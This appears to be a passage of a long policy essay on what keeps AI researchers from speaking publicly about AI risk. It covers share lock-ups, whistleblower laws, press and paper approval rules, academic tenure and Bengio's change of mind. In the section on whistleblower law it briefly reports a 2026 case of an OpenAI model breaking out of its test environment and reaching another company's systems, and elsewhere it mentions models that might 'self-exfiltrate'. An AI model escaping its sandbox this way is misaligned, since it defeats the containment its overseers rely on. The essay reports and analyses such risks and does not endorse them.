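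The value of shares a researcher already owns depends partly on the company's reputation. If her public warning lowered the share price by 1%, she would lose $50,000 on a $5 million holding, which might not deter her if she feared a catastrophe. But her colleagues would lose money too, and she might mind that more, much as Hinton disliked the thought of damaging Google.

Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public, in 2026, gives an idea of the sums involved. Insiders usually accept a "lock-up", which stops them from selling for some time after such a sale. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees, excluding the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. At the offer price of $83, those shares were worth about $26 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale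 Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) added that first-day sales could not exceed 10% of the group's locked-up securities. If that cap produced the figure of 315 million, the group held roughly 3.15 billion securities, worth about $260 billion at the offer price. This is a rough upper estimate, because some of the securities may be options, which holders must pay to exercise.

About nine-tenths of that wealth was therefore locked up after the first day. More shares become eligible for sale on four dates between 15 December 2026 and 2 February 2027, and others after each set of quarterly results over the following year. The lock-up doesn't restrict what staff may say, but it keeps their wealth tied to the share price for months, when many might otherwise have sold their shares and felt free to criticise.

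In July 2026 Reuters relayed a report that Anthropic was considering requiring all staff to sell shares through plans with dates fixed in advance, to avoid suspicions of insider trading. Such plans would prevent employees from timing a sale just before a damaging disclosure, but would also make it harder for managers to delay a critic's sales.

Owning shares gives Anthropic employees little say in how the company is run. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the special class of shares for employees carries votes only on certain limited matters. A worried employee could hold shares worth millions and still be able to change company policy only by persuading its leaders or speaking out.

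It is less certain that equity discourages all talk of danger. Dario Amodei, who has far more at stake than his staff, was warning about extinction while Anthropic was selling shares. Investors may even take such warnings as a sign that the product will be powerful. An employee who says that a particular model was not ready for release, or that a safety test was a sham, is more likely to hurt the share price. Like OpenAI's exit clause, equity most strongly discourages specific criticism of the employer.

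### When wealth buys independence

Money already cashed out has the opposite effect. Hinton's earnings at Google paid for much of his later freedom, and a scientist who leaves a frontier company at 35 with several million dollars in the bank may never need another salary. Barnes sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with her work at METR, so the company had no equity of hers to threaten by the time the exit papers became public.

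Going public could make this kind of independence more common. Staff at a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company allows it, so OpenAI's threat to exclude critics from its share sales was serious. Once a company's shares trade publicly and the lock-up ends, former employees can sell without the company's permission. If even a few hundred newly rich researchers decide to leave, the public may hear from many more former insiders in 2027 than it has until now.

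But many staff choose not to cash out. Whalesbook's *Anthropic Sale Held at $350B Valuation as Employees Keep Shares, Eye IPO* reported that in a private sale in 2026, employees kept so much of their equity that buyers could not get all the shares they wanted. Keeping the shares was profitable, since the offer price later that year valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion. The employees who hold the most shares are therefore partly those who kept them out of confidence in the company, so if they say little about danger, the shares may not be the reason.

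Kokotajlo and Saunders both spoke while they believed their equity was at risk, so the prospect of losing money does not silence everyone. But anyone who weighed the same risk and stayed silent to keep their equity is less likely to be known, because they would have had no reason to tell a journalist.

### Whom the law protects

In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech limits the government, not private employers. AI company employees must therefore usually rely on whistleblower laws for protection from dismissal for speaking out, and these laws cover only certain concerns raised with certain people.

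| Law | Protected concern | Protected audience | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Breaches of the law | Authorities; managers | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Danger from a "catastrophic risk"; breaches of SB 53 itself | Authorities; managers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's labour law | Breaches of the law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Public bodies; supervisors | In force |
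| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer; authorities; the public in limited cases | Since August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Breaches of the law; substantial and specific danger; security weaknesses | Federal officials; people inside the company | Bill |

The main gap in whistleblower protection concerns conduct that is dangerous but lawful. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose tests show that a new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that staff think are easy to get round, and publicly misrepresents the test results. A creative prosecutor might find a crime in this after a disaster, but an employee who quietly told the government before one could not be sure that the company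 had broken any law, so she would risk losing her job.

Sayidali and colleagues described a 2026 case in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. They argued that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. Federal employees have had protection for reporting "substantial and specific" dangers for decades, but protection for most private-sector workers depends on the kind of wrongdoing they report.

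California narrowed the gap with SB 53, its law on frontier AI. The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who works on something else and comes across a danger may not be covered. The danger must also come from a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Within those limits the law is fairly strong, because companies may not use contracts to prevent protected reports and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

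New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York rely on the state's general labour law. That law already covers substantial and specific dangers and, unlike California's SB 53, has no threshold of 50 casualties. It therefore covers a wider range of risks than SB 53, but most of the best-known American AI companies have their headquarters in California.

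The European Union is the exception in protecting people who speak to the public. Its whistleblower directive protects people who go to the press after an authority has received their report and failed to act in time. It also protects those who go straight to the press if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or that an authority would retaliate or do nothing. The concern must still relate to a breach of EU rules, which includes conduct that defeats the purpose of those rules. A general fear that AI may one day escape human control would be hard to fit within that definition.

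The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close much of the gap in American law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. No contract could waive these rights. However, Bullock and Arnold noted that the bill would probably not cover fears of highly speculative future harms, or anything said to the media or watchdog groups. So a company could probably still use a non-disparagement clause to stop former staff from criticising it in a newspaper.

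The bill was still before Congress in August 2026. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the protections' best chance of reaching a vote. Prospects for AI legislation in general then worsened. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, found it unclear whether senators would introduce a joint bill before the November election. These setbacks did not by themselves defeat the amendment, because the defence bill is a separate route.

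Congress could also weaken state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. If the override covered SB 53's whistleblower section, employees in California would depend on whatever federal protection replaced it.

Even a generous statute may not help an employee who has been dismissed, because the employee has to connect the dismissal to the report and companies usually give another reason, as OpenAI did in the disputed dismissals of 2026. Rewards can make the risk more acceptable. Between 2012 and mid-2025, the SEC paid 444 whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion, an average of about $5 million each, which is more than Kokotajlo stood to lose. But the SEC pays for information about securities violations, and a warning that a lawful model is dangerous would not normally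 qualify.

Better protection for reports to authorities would not necessarily make public debate more representative. A regulator may act on a confidential report without the public hearing of it. Some worried employees who would otherwise have gone to a journalist might make a protected report instead, so the public would hear from fewer of them even as the government learned more.

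## Company approval of interviews, posts and papers

Employees of frontier AI companies usually need the company's permission before they talk to a journalist on the record. Large companies in most industries have such a rule, because readers tend to mistake an employee's opinion for the employer's and a careless answer can reveal a product plan.

Rules requiring company approval formally cover reassuring comments as well as alarming ones. Fortune (2025) collected reactions when OpenAI lowered the priority of manipulation by its models in its safety framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake under his own name. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it seemed reasonable to deal with the problem through the terms of service, but he would speak only anonymously because his employer had not authorised him to comment.

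### How permission works

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, described these rules in unusual detail in a 2025 reply on the forum LessWrong. He was responding to Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau, who had urged worried safety researchers at AI companies to call publicly for a ban on artificial general intelligence. Nanda presented his account as a general picture of how large, image-conscious companies behave and quoted no Google rule, so it is an insider's informed guess.

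On his account, a company lets researchers talk to journalists or appear on podcasts if it trusts them not to prompt a hostile headline about what "a safety researcher at company A" said. They may hold startling opinions if they don't voice them in that role. The press office often insists on the right to edit a podcast before release, and the hosts have a reason to agree because they will want other guests from the company. Researchers can also make a remark less quotable by using technical words, such as saying that a model might "self-exfiltrate" rather than escape from the data centre.

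The penalty for a blunt interview is fairly mild. Nanda expected that a researcher who caused trouble would probably stop getting permission, perhaps after a warning. He thought someone who kept going on prominent podcasts against instructions and saying inflammatory things might lose their job, but he was not confident even of that. Still, a mild penalty can be a strong deterrent if it lasts. A researcher who hopes to give twenty interviews, and expects to lose permission if she is blunt, would give up nineteen chances to discuss her work by being blunt in the first.

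Requiring company approval also changes who is available to interview. Suppose a company lets ten blunt researchers and ten careful ones talk to the press, then withdraws permission from each blunt one after a single interview. Only the careful ones can still give interviews, so the company's researchers all sound measured in the press, even though it has dismissed nobody and nobody has changed their mind.

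Companies seem to be more relaxed about personal posts. Nanda considered an unauthorised media appearance a much bigger offence than a provocative tweet, even one that went viral, and thought a company might never notice a remark on an obscure blog. The LessWrong discussion partly supports this. One OpenAI employee repeated there that it was really bad to race to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to make it safe. Another thought the odds of such an AI killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades were "tiny" and felt good about speeding up OpenAI's work. An Anthropic employee called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless, and reported regularly saying so inside the company with few social consequences. But few members of the public read LessWrong, so these posts are weak evidence of what the same companies would accept on television.

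Staff may also be more afraid than the rules warrant. One commenter who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly, which was worse at OpenAI, although in hindsight there was often nothing definite to be afraid of. For a time this person hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI, yet still dreaded doing anything that might get them fired. A more liberal media policy might not have removed this fear.

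### The dispute over cautious interviews

Bagiński and Buteau addressed only safety researchers who already believed the race between companies was unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban. They wanted them to say so, and to press their employers to promise that nobody would suffer for it. They also wanted outsiders to praise those who spoke out, and to be deeply sceptical about the motives of those who joined a company and kept quiet.

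Nanda declined, partly because he disagreed with them. He did not think a ban was politically achievable, or that making AI safe was so hard that every current plan would fail. He asked readers to consider disagreement as an explanation before concluding that his job had corrupted him. Other employees who stay silent may also disagree rather than be afraid. However, disagreement explains silence about a ban better than silence about the danger, since a person can be very worried and still think a ban is a poor remedy. Another researcher in the discussion had signed several open letters about AI risk but feared that calling for a pause too early would use up political support that a later pause would need.

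Nanda also wanted to protect his influence. He believes that researchers inside a company can make its models safer, and he worried that public statements would lead senior managers to see safety staff as troublemakers. He preferred internal memos and company chat channels, where the colleagues he needed to persuade would read his argument. In an interview that year with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, he said he thinks a safety team can make a difference because an organisation of more than about a thousand people does not act like a single decision-maker. Many useful safety measures that nobody opposes, he said, will happen late or never unless someone pushes for them.

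Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, objected that cautious interviews leave the impression that scientists have things under control. In a typical podcast about AI safety research, he said, a cheerful expert explains promising methods with none of the horror that he thinks should accompany a more than 5% chance of destroying everything humanity has built. Company staff do say that there are risks, but Soares thought this was very different from saying that everyone, including their own employer, should stop. He reported that several elected officials had noticed that company staff don't call for a stop.

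Soares asked researchers only for a friendly aside, before or after the technical discussion, that the whole situation was mad and that stopping would be better. He accepted that a company could reasonably object to an employee who went from podcast to podcast attacking the industry for two hours at a time. But Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies were already calling the situation dangerous. If a company withdrew permission over a similar passing remark, he thought the researcher would probably do better to leave and say why. He accepted that a Google press officer might issue a first warning out of bureaucratic habit, and saw that as a good opportunity to make the company decide its actual policy.

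Nanda conceded part of this. In interviews he says only things he believes, and avoids topics where he can't say anything worthwhile. He admitted that people who watched his 80,000 Hours interview and thought he was fully speaking his mind might draw wrong conclusions, which he considered a real drawback but an acceptable one. He thinks audiences should assume that anyone who represents a large company is holding something back.

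Audiences may not be very good at allowing for what a speaker withholds; the players in Jin and Luca's disclosure game were not. If podcast listeners are similar, Soares is right that careful interviews make worried researchers sound calmer than they are, even if Nanda is also right that his caution gains him influence. They disagree about which matters more, and neither could say how much influence is gained or how much understanding is lost.

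Soares wanted many company researchers to ask for a halt, and Nanda said he would be shocked if more than 50 out of thousands did. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026. The petition does not refute Nanda, because wanting to control the pace of development is not the same as asking for one's employer to be shut down. But it suggests that company staff will take a public position in large numbers when they can do it together.

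Some reticence has little to do with employers. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he never publicly estimates the probability of catastrophe, because listeners give too much weight to prominent people's guesses and being good at interpretability does not make someone a good forecaster. A tenured professor could refuse for the same reasons. Pressure can also come from people worried about AI risk. One commenter warned that if speaking out became the norm, safety researchers would face peer pressure to make statements more extreme than their beliefs. The scepticism that Bagiński and Buteau recommended towards everyone who stays quiet could create that pressure and lead researchers to express more alarm than they feel.

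### Review of research papers

Companies also review their scientists' papers before publication. Much of this review is a routine check for trade secrets and mistakes. Disputes arise when authors believe that reviewers object to their conclusions.

The best-known dispute took place at Google in December 2020. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* lists it among the technology industry's most public rows. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the dangers of ever larger language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from internet text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying, including that Google explain who had reviewed the paper and how, and offered to discuss a leaving date if it refused. Google replied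 that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru has always said that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, then the head of AI at Google, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for review one day before its deadline, though the process required two weeks. He added that it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues answered that reviewers often cleared papers at short notice. The paper was still published the following March with Gebru's name on it, but the dispute may have discouraged other staff from arguing with reviewers.

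In late December 2020 Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" earlier that year. Authors had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before working on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One manager told researchers who had written a paper on recommendation software to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. This is the clearest documented example of a company steering research towards reassurance. Dean said publicly that Google supported research on AI ethics and was working to improve its review process.

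In 2025, Google DeepMind's restrictions seemed to have more to do with competition. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to the Financial Times, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reported that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months and that researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing Google's 2017 papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

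A six-month delay for strategic papers holds back both good and bad news about what models can do, but other refusals were less neutral. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relayed claims that the company had held back work showing its own models performing worse than others, as well as work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The latter is harder to explain as self-promotion. One scientist told the Financial Times that DeepMind feared looking as if it were retaliating against a competitor. DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and said that it gave the affected firm time to fix them first. Whatever the motive, an outsider who read only DeepMind's published papers would have learned of fewer faults in both companies'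 products than its scientists had found.

OpenAI has faced a similar complaint about its economic research. In December 2025, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarised a Wired report that the company had grown more guarded about publishing negative findings, such as data on jobs AI might replace. At least two employees had reportedly left over this, including Tom Cunningham, a data scientist who moved to METR. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a memo that the company should discuss hard subjects but, as the leading developer of AI, should also build solutions. A spokesman said that the economics team did rigorous work and had expanded under the company's first chief economist. This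 account relies largely on people who left unhappy, and outsiders cannot judge whether the unpublished findings were sound without seeing them.

Reviewers can also frustrate a researcher without banning anything. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, left that year partly because he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He thought some limits on publication were reasonable in industry and had helped write OpenAI's own, but they had become too restrictive for him. He did not accuse the company of bad faith, and OpenAI said it fully supported his decision to do independent research.

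Companies have also tried to influence what outsiders publish. In 2023 Sam Altman was angry with Helen Toner, an academic on OpenAI's board, over a paper she had co-written that compared the company's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. He argued that criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight, while she defended the paper as academic analysis. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models could publish. The companies were concerned that the findings could expose trade secrets. That is a real risk when evaluators see unreleased systems, but evaluators are supposed to be able to report what company scientists cannot, and this control would subject some of their findings to the same restrictions.

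### Published policies on speaking out

AI companies' published policies on speaking out mainly cover reports of wrongdoing or danger, and are little help to a researcher who wants to give an interview. Under the policy OpenAI (2026) issued in January, staff may raise concerns about a model's safety even if nobody has broken a rule. They may also go to any outside authority, such as a regulator or Congress, without telling the company first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who does so in good faith.

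OpenAI's policy lists leaking confidential information to the media as misconduct, along with theft and bribery. An appendix for staff in the European Union notes that the law there gives limited protection to public disclosure. In its notice about the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It wrote that current and former employees were still forbidden to reveal trade secrets, and gave the technology's importance to American national security as a reason. The policy has no rule on whether an employee may tell a newspaper, using only public facts, that AI is dangerous.

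In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier company's. Anthropic had published a narrower policy that covered breaches of its own safety framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not yet published theirs, although AIWI noted elsewhere that some companies had released fragments.

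A company's whistleblowing policy may be good even if it is unpublished. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked five of them about their policies, and at least two said they had one but kept it private, according to its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The European Union's code of practice for AI companies encourages publication by listing a policy posted on the company's website as an example of a healthy attitude to risk, according to the institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). Some Google DeepMind researchers wanted more than a whistleblowing policy and sought release from confidentiality agreements so that they could discuss the dangers of AI in public, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

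Even a detailed policy leaves a lot to the company's discretion. AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 earlier recommendations, but that OpenAI's promise not to retaliate might not be enforceable in court beyond what the law already required. AIWI also cited research in which people who had reported internally accounted for more than 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most employees with a concern probably tell a manager first, so that figure does not show that reporting internally is riskier than reporting outside the company.

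Employees can also find it hard to know what the rules are. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote that the company had been developing its policies on contact with outside investigators while they were doing the work. They believed they had followed the norms of the time, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. If the three are right that their former colleagues can no longer tell what is allowed, cautious employees will say less than the rules allow.

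### Whether reassuring statements pass more easily

Nobody has measured whether companies approve reassuring statements more readily than alarming ones. A good test would use a company's records of what staff asked to say, which requests it refused and what it changed in the rest. Even those records could be misleading, because people who expect a refusal often don't ask. Suppose 100 calm researchers ask to speak and the company approves 90. Of 100 worried researchers who would like to speak, 80 don't ask, and the other 20 submit cautious drafts, of which the company approves 18. The approval rate is 90% in both groups, but the public hears from 90 calm researchers and only 18 worried ones.

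The disputes over papers suggest that findings that reflect badly on a company's products are harder to get approved. Google's managers asked for a more positive tone, and no company in these cases asked its scientists for a more negative one. But complaints don't reliably show how often this happens, because researchers who feel censored have more reason to contact a journalist than those whose papers are approved without trouble.

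These disputes also concerned bias, energy use, jobs and the performance of particular models, and none was about human extinction. Companies have let people on both sides speak about that subject. Yann LeCun dismissed the danger freely while he worked at Meta, and the heads of several companies have warned of it. Nanda, who is neither a chief executive nor a sceptic, found that public opinion had shifted enough that he and his colleagues could say a fair amount about the risks being real. It was harder to say in an interview that the companies, including one's own, ought to stop. If his experience is typical, approval rules hide what researchers think of their employers and what they want governments to do more than they hide how many researchers think AI is dangerous.

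## Tenure, retirement, funding and reputation in universities

Most professors can talk to journalists without asking permission. In Switzerland, about 80% need no approval from their institution (Rauchfleisch, Schäfer and Siegen, *Beyond the ivory tower*, 2021). But this freedom doesn't explain why the best-known academic warnings about AI come from older and more eminent professors, since new assistant professors have it too.

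Senior academics may be prominent in public discussion of AI risk because tenured professors are hard to dismiss and retired ones have no job to lose. They may instead be prominent because journalists call famous people, and researchers tend to become famous late in their careers. Or older researchers may really be more worried, because long experience has changed what they believe.

If job security matters most in determining who speaks publicly about risk, many younger researchers share the worry but keep quiet, so public debate understates the field's worry. If fame matters most, the press isn't asking younger researchers, who may or may not share the worry. If experience matters most, younger researchers are less worried than the researchers the public hears from, so public debate overstates the field's worry, though the older researchers might still be right.

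| Explanation | Views in anonymous surveys | Statements that need no journalist, such as blog posts | News coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less to lose | Similar at all career stages | Worried researchers speak more after tenure or retirement | Includes secure but little-known professors |
| Fame | Similar at all career stages | Little difference by career stage | Famous people dominate on both sides |
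| Experience | Older researchers more worried | Older speakers more worried than younger ones | Older speakers more worried than younger ones |

The best test of whether tenure makes AI researchers more likely to speak publicly about risk would follow the same researchers before and after they receive it. Tenure increases a professor's job security on a known date, while fame and experience build up slowly. If worried researchers tended to start speaking in the year after they got tenure, job security would be the likely reason. Nobody appears to have done such a study of AI researchers, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

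### Tenure and self-censorship

Tenure seems to make little difference to how freely professors speak. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues invited 4,603 psychologists at leading American universities to take an anonymous survey, and 470 responded. Professors read ten contentious conclusions, mostly about race, sex and politics, and rated from 0 to 100 how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs about each one if it came up in a professional setting. Tenured professors averaged 40.0 and untenured professors 40.6. With a sample of this size, a true gap of much more than six points is unlikely.

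Tenured professors were also about as afraid of dismissal as untenured ones (17 against 20 on the same kind of scale). Both groups worried far more about attacks on social media (64), ostracism by colleagues (55) and insulting labels (53). Clark and colleagues suggested that tenure makes no difference because it doesn't protect against any of these.

A larger survey did find that academics without tenure were more likely to censor themselves, in every professional setting it covered. *Silence in the Classroom* (Honeycutt, 2024), written for a free-speech organisation called the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, reported on 6,269 academics at 55 American colleges and universities. The difference was modest, at nine percentage points for hiding political views and five for self-censorship in emails or class discussions, according to Deseret News (2025). The two surveys conflict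 less than they seem to, because a sample thirteen times as large can detect a difference that the smaller one would miss.

Neither survey followed anyone through a tenure decision, so the gap between tenured and untenured researchers could be smaller than the effect of tenure. Someone who has spent six years being careful may stay careful out of habit after getting tenure, and some of the most outspoken candidates may never have got it.

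It is also uncertain how far these results apply to AI. A psychologist who discusses race and intelligence risks moral condemnation, whereas an AI researcher who discusses extinction has more often risked looking foolish. Looking foolish is especially damaging before tenure, when senior colleagues are judging a candidate's work, so tenure could matter more in AI than in psychology. But an AI researcher who fails to get tenure can often find a better-paid job in industry, which makes failure less frightening. These surveys are reason to doubt that tenure alone explains the prominence of senior researchers, but we can't tell from them how much it contributes.

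Retired professors are harder still to assess, because Clark and colleagues counted emeritus professors as tenured and the Swiss survey excluded retired professors. Retirement may well free people more than tenure does, because a tenured professor still has students to protect and an emeritus professor usually has few. The psychologists rated their fear that speaking out would harm students and colleagues at 41 out of 100. In AI, where most new PhDs in the United States and Canada take jobs in industry, a professor who antagonises Google might reasonably worry about her students' internships.

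### Whom journalists call

The evidence that fame brings media attention is stronger. Rauchfleisch and colleagues asked all 5,859 professors in Swiss universities, from assistant to full professors, how often they had professional contact with journalists in the past year, and 1,151 completed the questionnaire. The median was three contacts, but about 10% of respondents had half of all contacts.

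The researchers then estimated how much each characteristic mattered, holding the others constant. Professors who ran a department or held another management post had about 32% more contacts with the press than other professors. Those whose publication output was one standard deviation higher had about 21% more. Those who did not have to seek approval had about 31% more, which suggests that even a university's mild controls may reduce contact with the press. Age and years in research made no clear difference.

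The result for age is what the fame explanation predicts. Older professors have had more time to publish and to rise to the top of a department, and these achievements attract journalists. A professor of 45 with the same record and post as one of 65 would get about as many calls. The result is some evidence against the idea that people speak more as they become more secure, but most of these conversations were probably about research that nobody would be punished for discussing. The survey also counted every contact, whoever started it, so some of the professors with the most contacts may have called the journalists themselves.

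*Interactions with the Mass Media* (Peters, Brossard and colleagues, 2008) found that scientists' contact with journalists depended on their leadership roles, productivity and personal attitudes. The survey covered more than 1,350 researchers in epidemiology and stem-cell science in the United States, Japan and three European countries, according to Physics World's *Quote me fairly, I'm a scientist!* (2008). *Engagement present and future*, a survey of students and faculty, found that graduate students hardly ever talk to reporters. Their average answer was below "less than once per year", while the faculty average was between that and "a few times a year".

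*Female expertise in public discourses*, a study of scientists in the German media, lists the qualities that make an expert valuable to journalists. They include age and scientific reputation, but also strong opinions, availability and previous media appearances. A researcher who gives one good interview is therefore more likely to be asked for another.

People can get media coverage without scientific standing. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* ranked climate scientists and people who reject mainstream climate science by how many articles mentioned them, then compared the two groups rank by rank, starting with the most-covered person in each. The contrarians consistently got more coverage. Reporters can evidently make someone prominent for disagreeing with the field, so an AI researcher may be famous without being respected by colleagues.

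Fame brings press attention to researchers who play down AI risk as well as to those who warn about it. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the press has reported his scepticism about AI risk for years. If journalists mostly choose whom to quote by fame, the researchers in the public debate will be older than the field as a whole, but not necessarily more worried.

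Press coverage is a less reliable guide to opinion in a field when journalists rely on its most famous researchers, because there are so few of them. If a field is evenly split, fame is unrelated to opinion, and journalists call only the ten most famous researchers, at least seven of the ten will be on the same side about a third of the time by chance. The public would then see a lopsided debate even though no researcher had hidden a view and no journalist had favoured either side.

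### Bengio's account of changing his mind

Bengio's career is the best-documented evidence on whether experience changes belief. He had been doing AI research since 1986 and had a secure university post, but he did not warn publicly about losing control of AI until 2023. Later that year, he explained the delay in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He already knew the argument that superhuman machines could be disastrous if people lose control of them, and had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which makes that argument. He understood it intellectually but did not take in what it meant for his own work, and he carried on "somehow looking the other way".

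He thought then that human-level AI was decades or even centuries away and that society would benefit greatly from AI long before it reached that level. The systems in his laboratory were so much less capable than people that it was hard to feel threatened by them. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, but he was content to keep trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately.

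When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. He had not expected machines to master language so soon, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress on the kind of reasoning he had been working on. He had also spent more than two years on a new training method that he thought might close the remaining gap. He became 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive within 5 to 20 years. He signed the letter calling for a pause, read more about safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

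Accepting this was painful because it meant questioning the value of his life's work. He wrote that people want to think of themselves as good, and tend to brush such thoughts aside or find comfort in reassuring arguments. He said he constantly thought about the future of his 20-month-old grandchild. He also warned that people on both sides of the debate, himself included, could be biased.

Job security and fame cannot explain when Bengio began warning about AI risk. He had both before 2023 but did not warn anyone, because he was not yet very worried. They may have mattered once he was, since he could announce his change of mind without fearing for his job.

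His account is better evidence that beliefs changed than that long experience changed them. He was still fairly calm after more than thirty years of research, then became alarmed over a few months of seeing new models, which younger researchers saw too. His expertise probably helped him recognise what was new about the models, but his long career gave him more reason to resist the conclusion. A student with no life's work to defend might have accepted it more easily.

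LeCun has about as much experience as Bengio but reached a very different conclusion. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio described many debates with LeCun, whom he called a friend and whose views on some of these questions were far from his own. Bengio's explanation is also a recollection, made after he had become a campaigner, and people tend to remember their reasons for changing their minds as simpler than they were.

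### What company staff and academics told interviewers

Academics can also face pressure from each other. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed researchers about the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). An "intelligence explosion" would follow if each generation of AI built a better one, ever faster and eventually without human help. The interviews were anonymous and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each.

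The team invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. The team found seven by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and eight through workshops at two AI conferences. The other ten came through recommendations from earlier participants and through professional contacts, some made in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study.

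| Participants | Number |
|---|---|
| Scientists at frontier AI companies | 7 |
| Former scientists at those companies | 4 |
| Professors | 3 |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 1 |
| PhD students | 5 |
| Others in industry | 3 |
| Non-profit researchers | 2 |

Twenty of the 25 researchers considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Academics were more sceptical than company scientists about explosive growth and more often thought major obstacles remained.

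The two groups also described different workplaces. All seven scientists at frontier companies reported regular discussions of the subject at work. One said the company's leaders raised these worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. A professor said that "skepticism is like a cultural thing in academia" and that people there who don't criticise an idea seem uninformed. A PhD student said that anyone in academia who raised such scenarios risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people in Silicon Valley discussed the same ideas freely.

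A company scientist said that people in academic settings felt they couldn't talk about the subject or they would "lose funding or something". This was an outsider's impression, and no academic quoted in the study reported having such a fear.

Participants attributed the divide partly to company scientists having watched models improve from the inside and seen earlier objections fail. Some said that people who already believed in rapid progress tended to leave universities for frontier companies. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies need investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. If the sceptics are right, people inside companies discuss an intelligence explosion freely partly because the idea is good for business.

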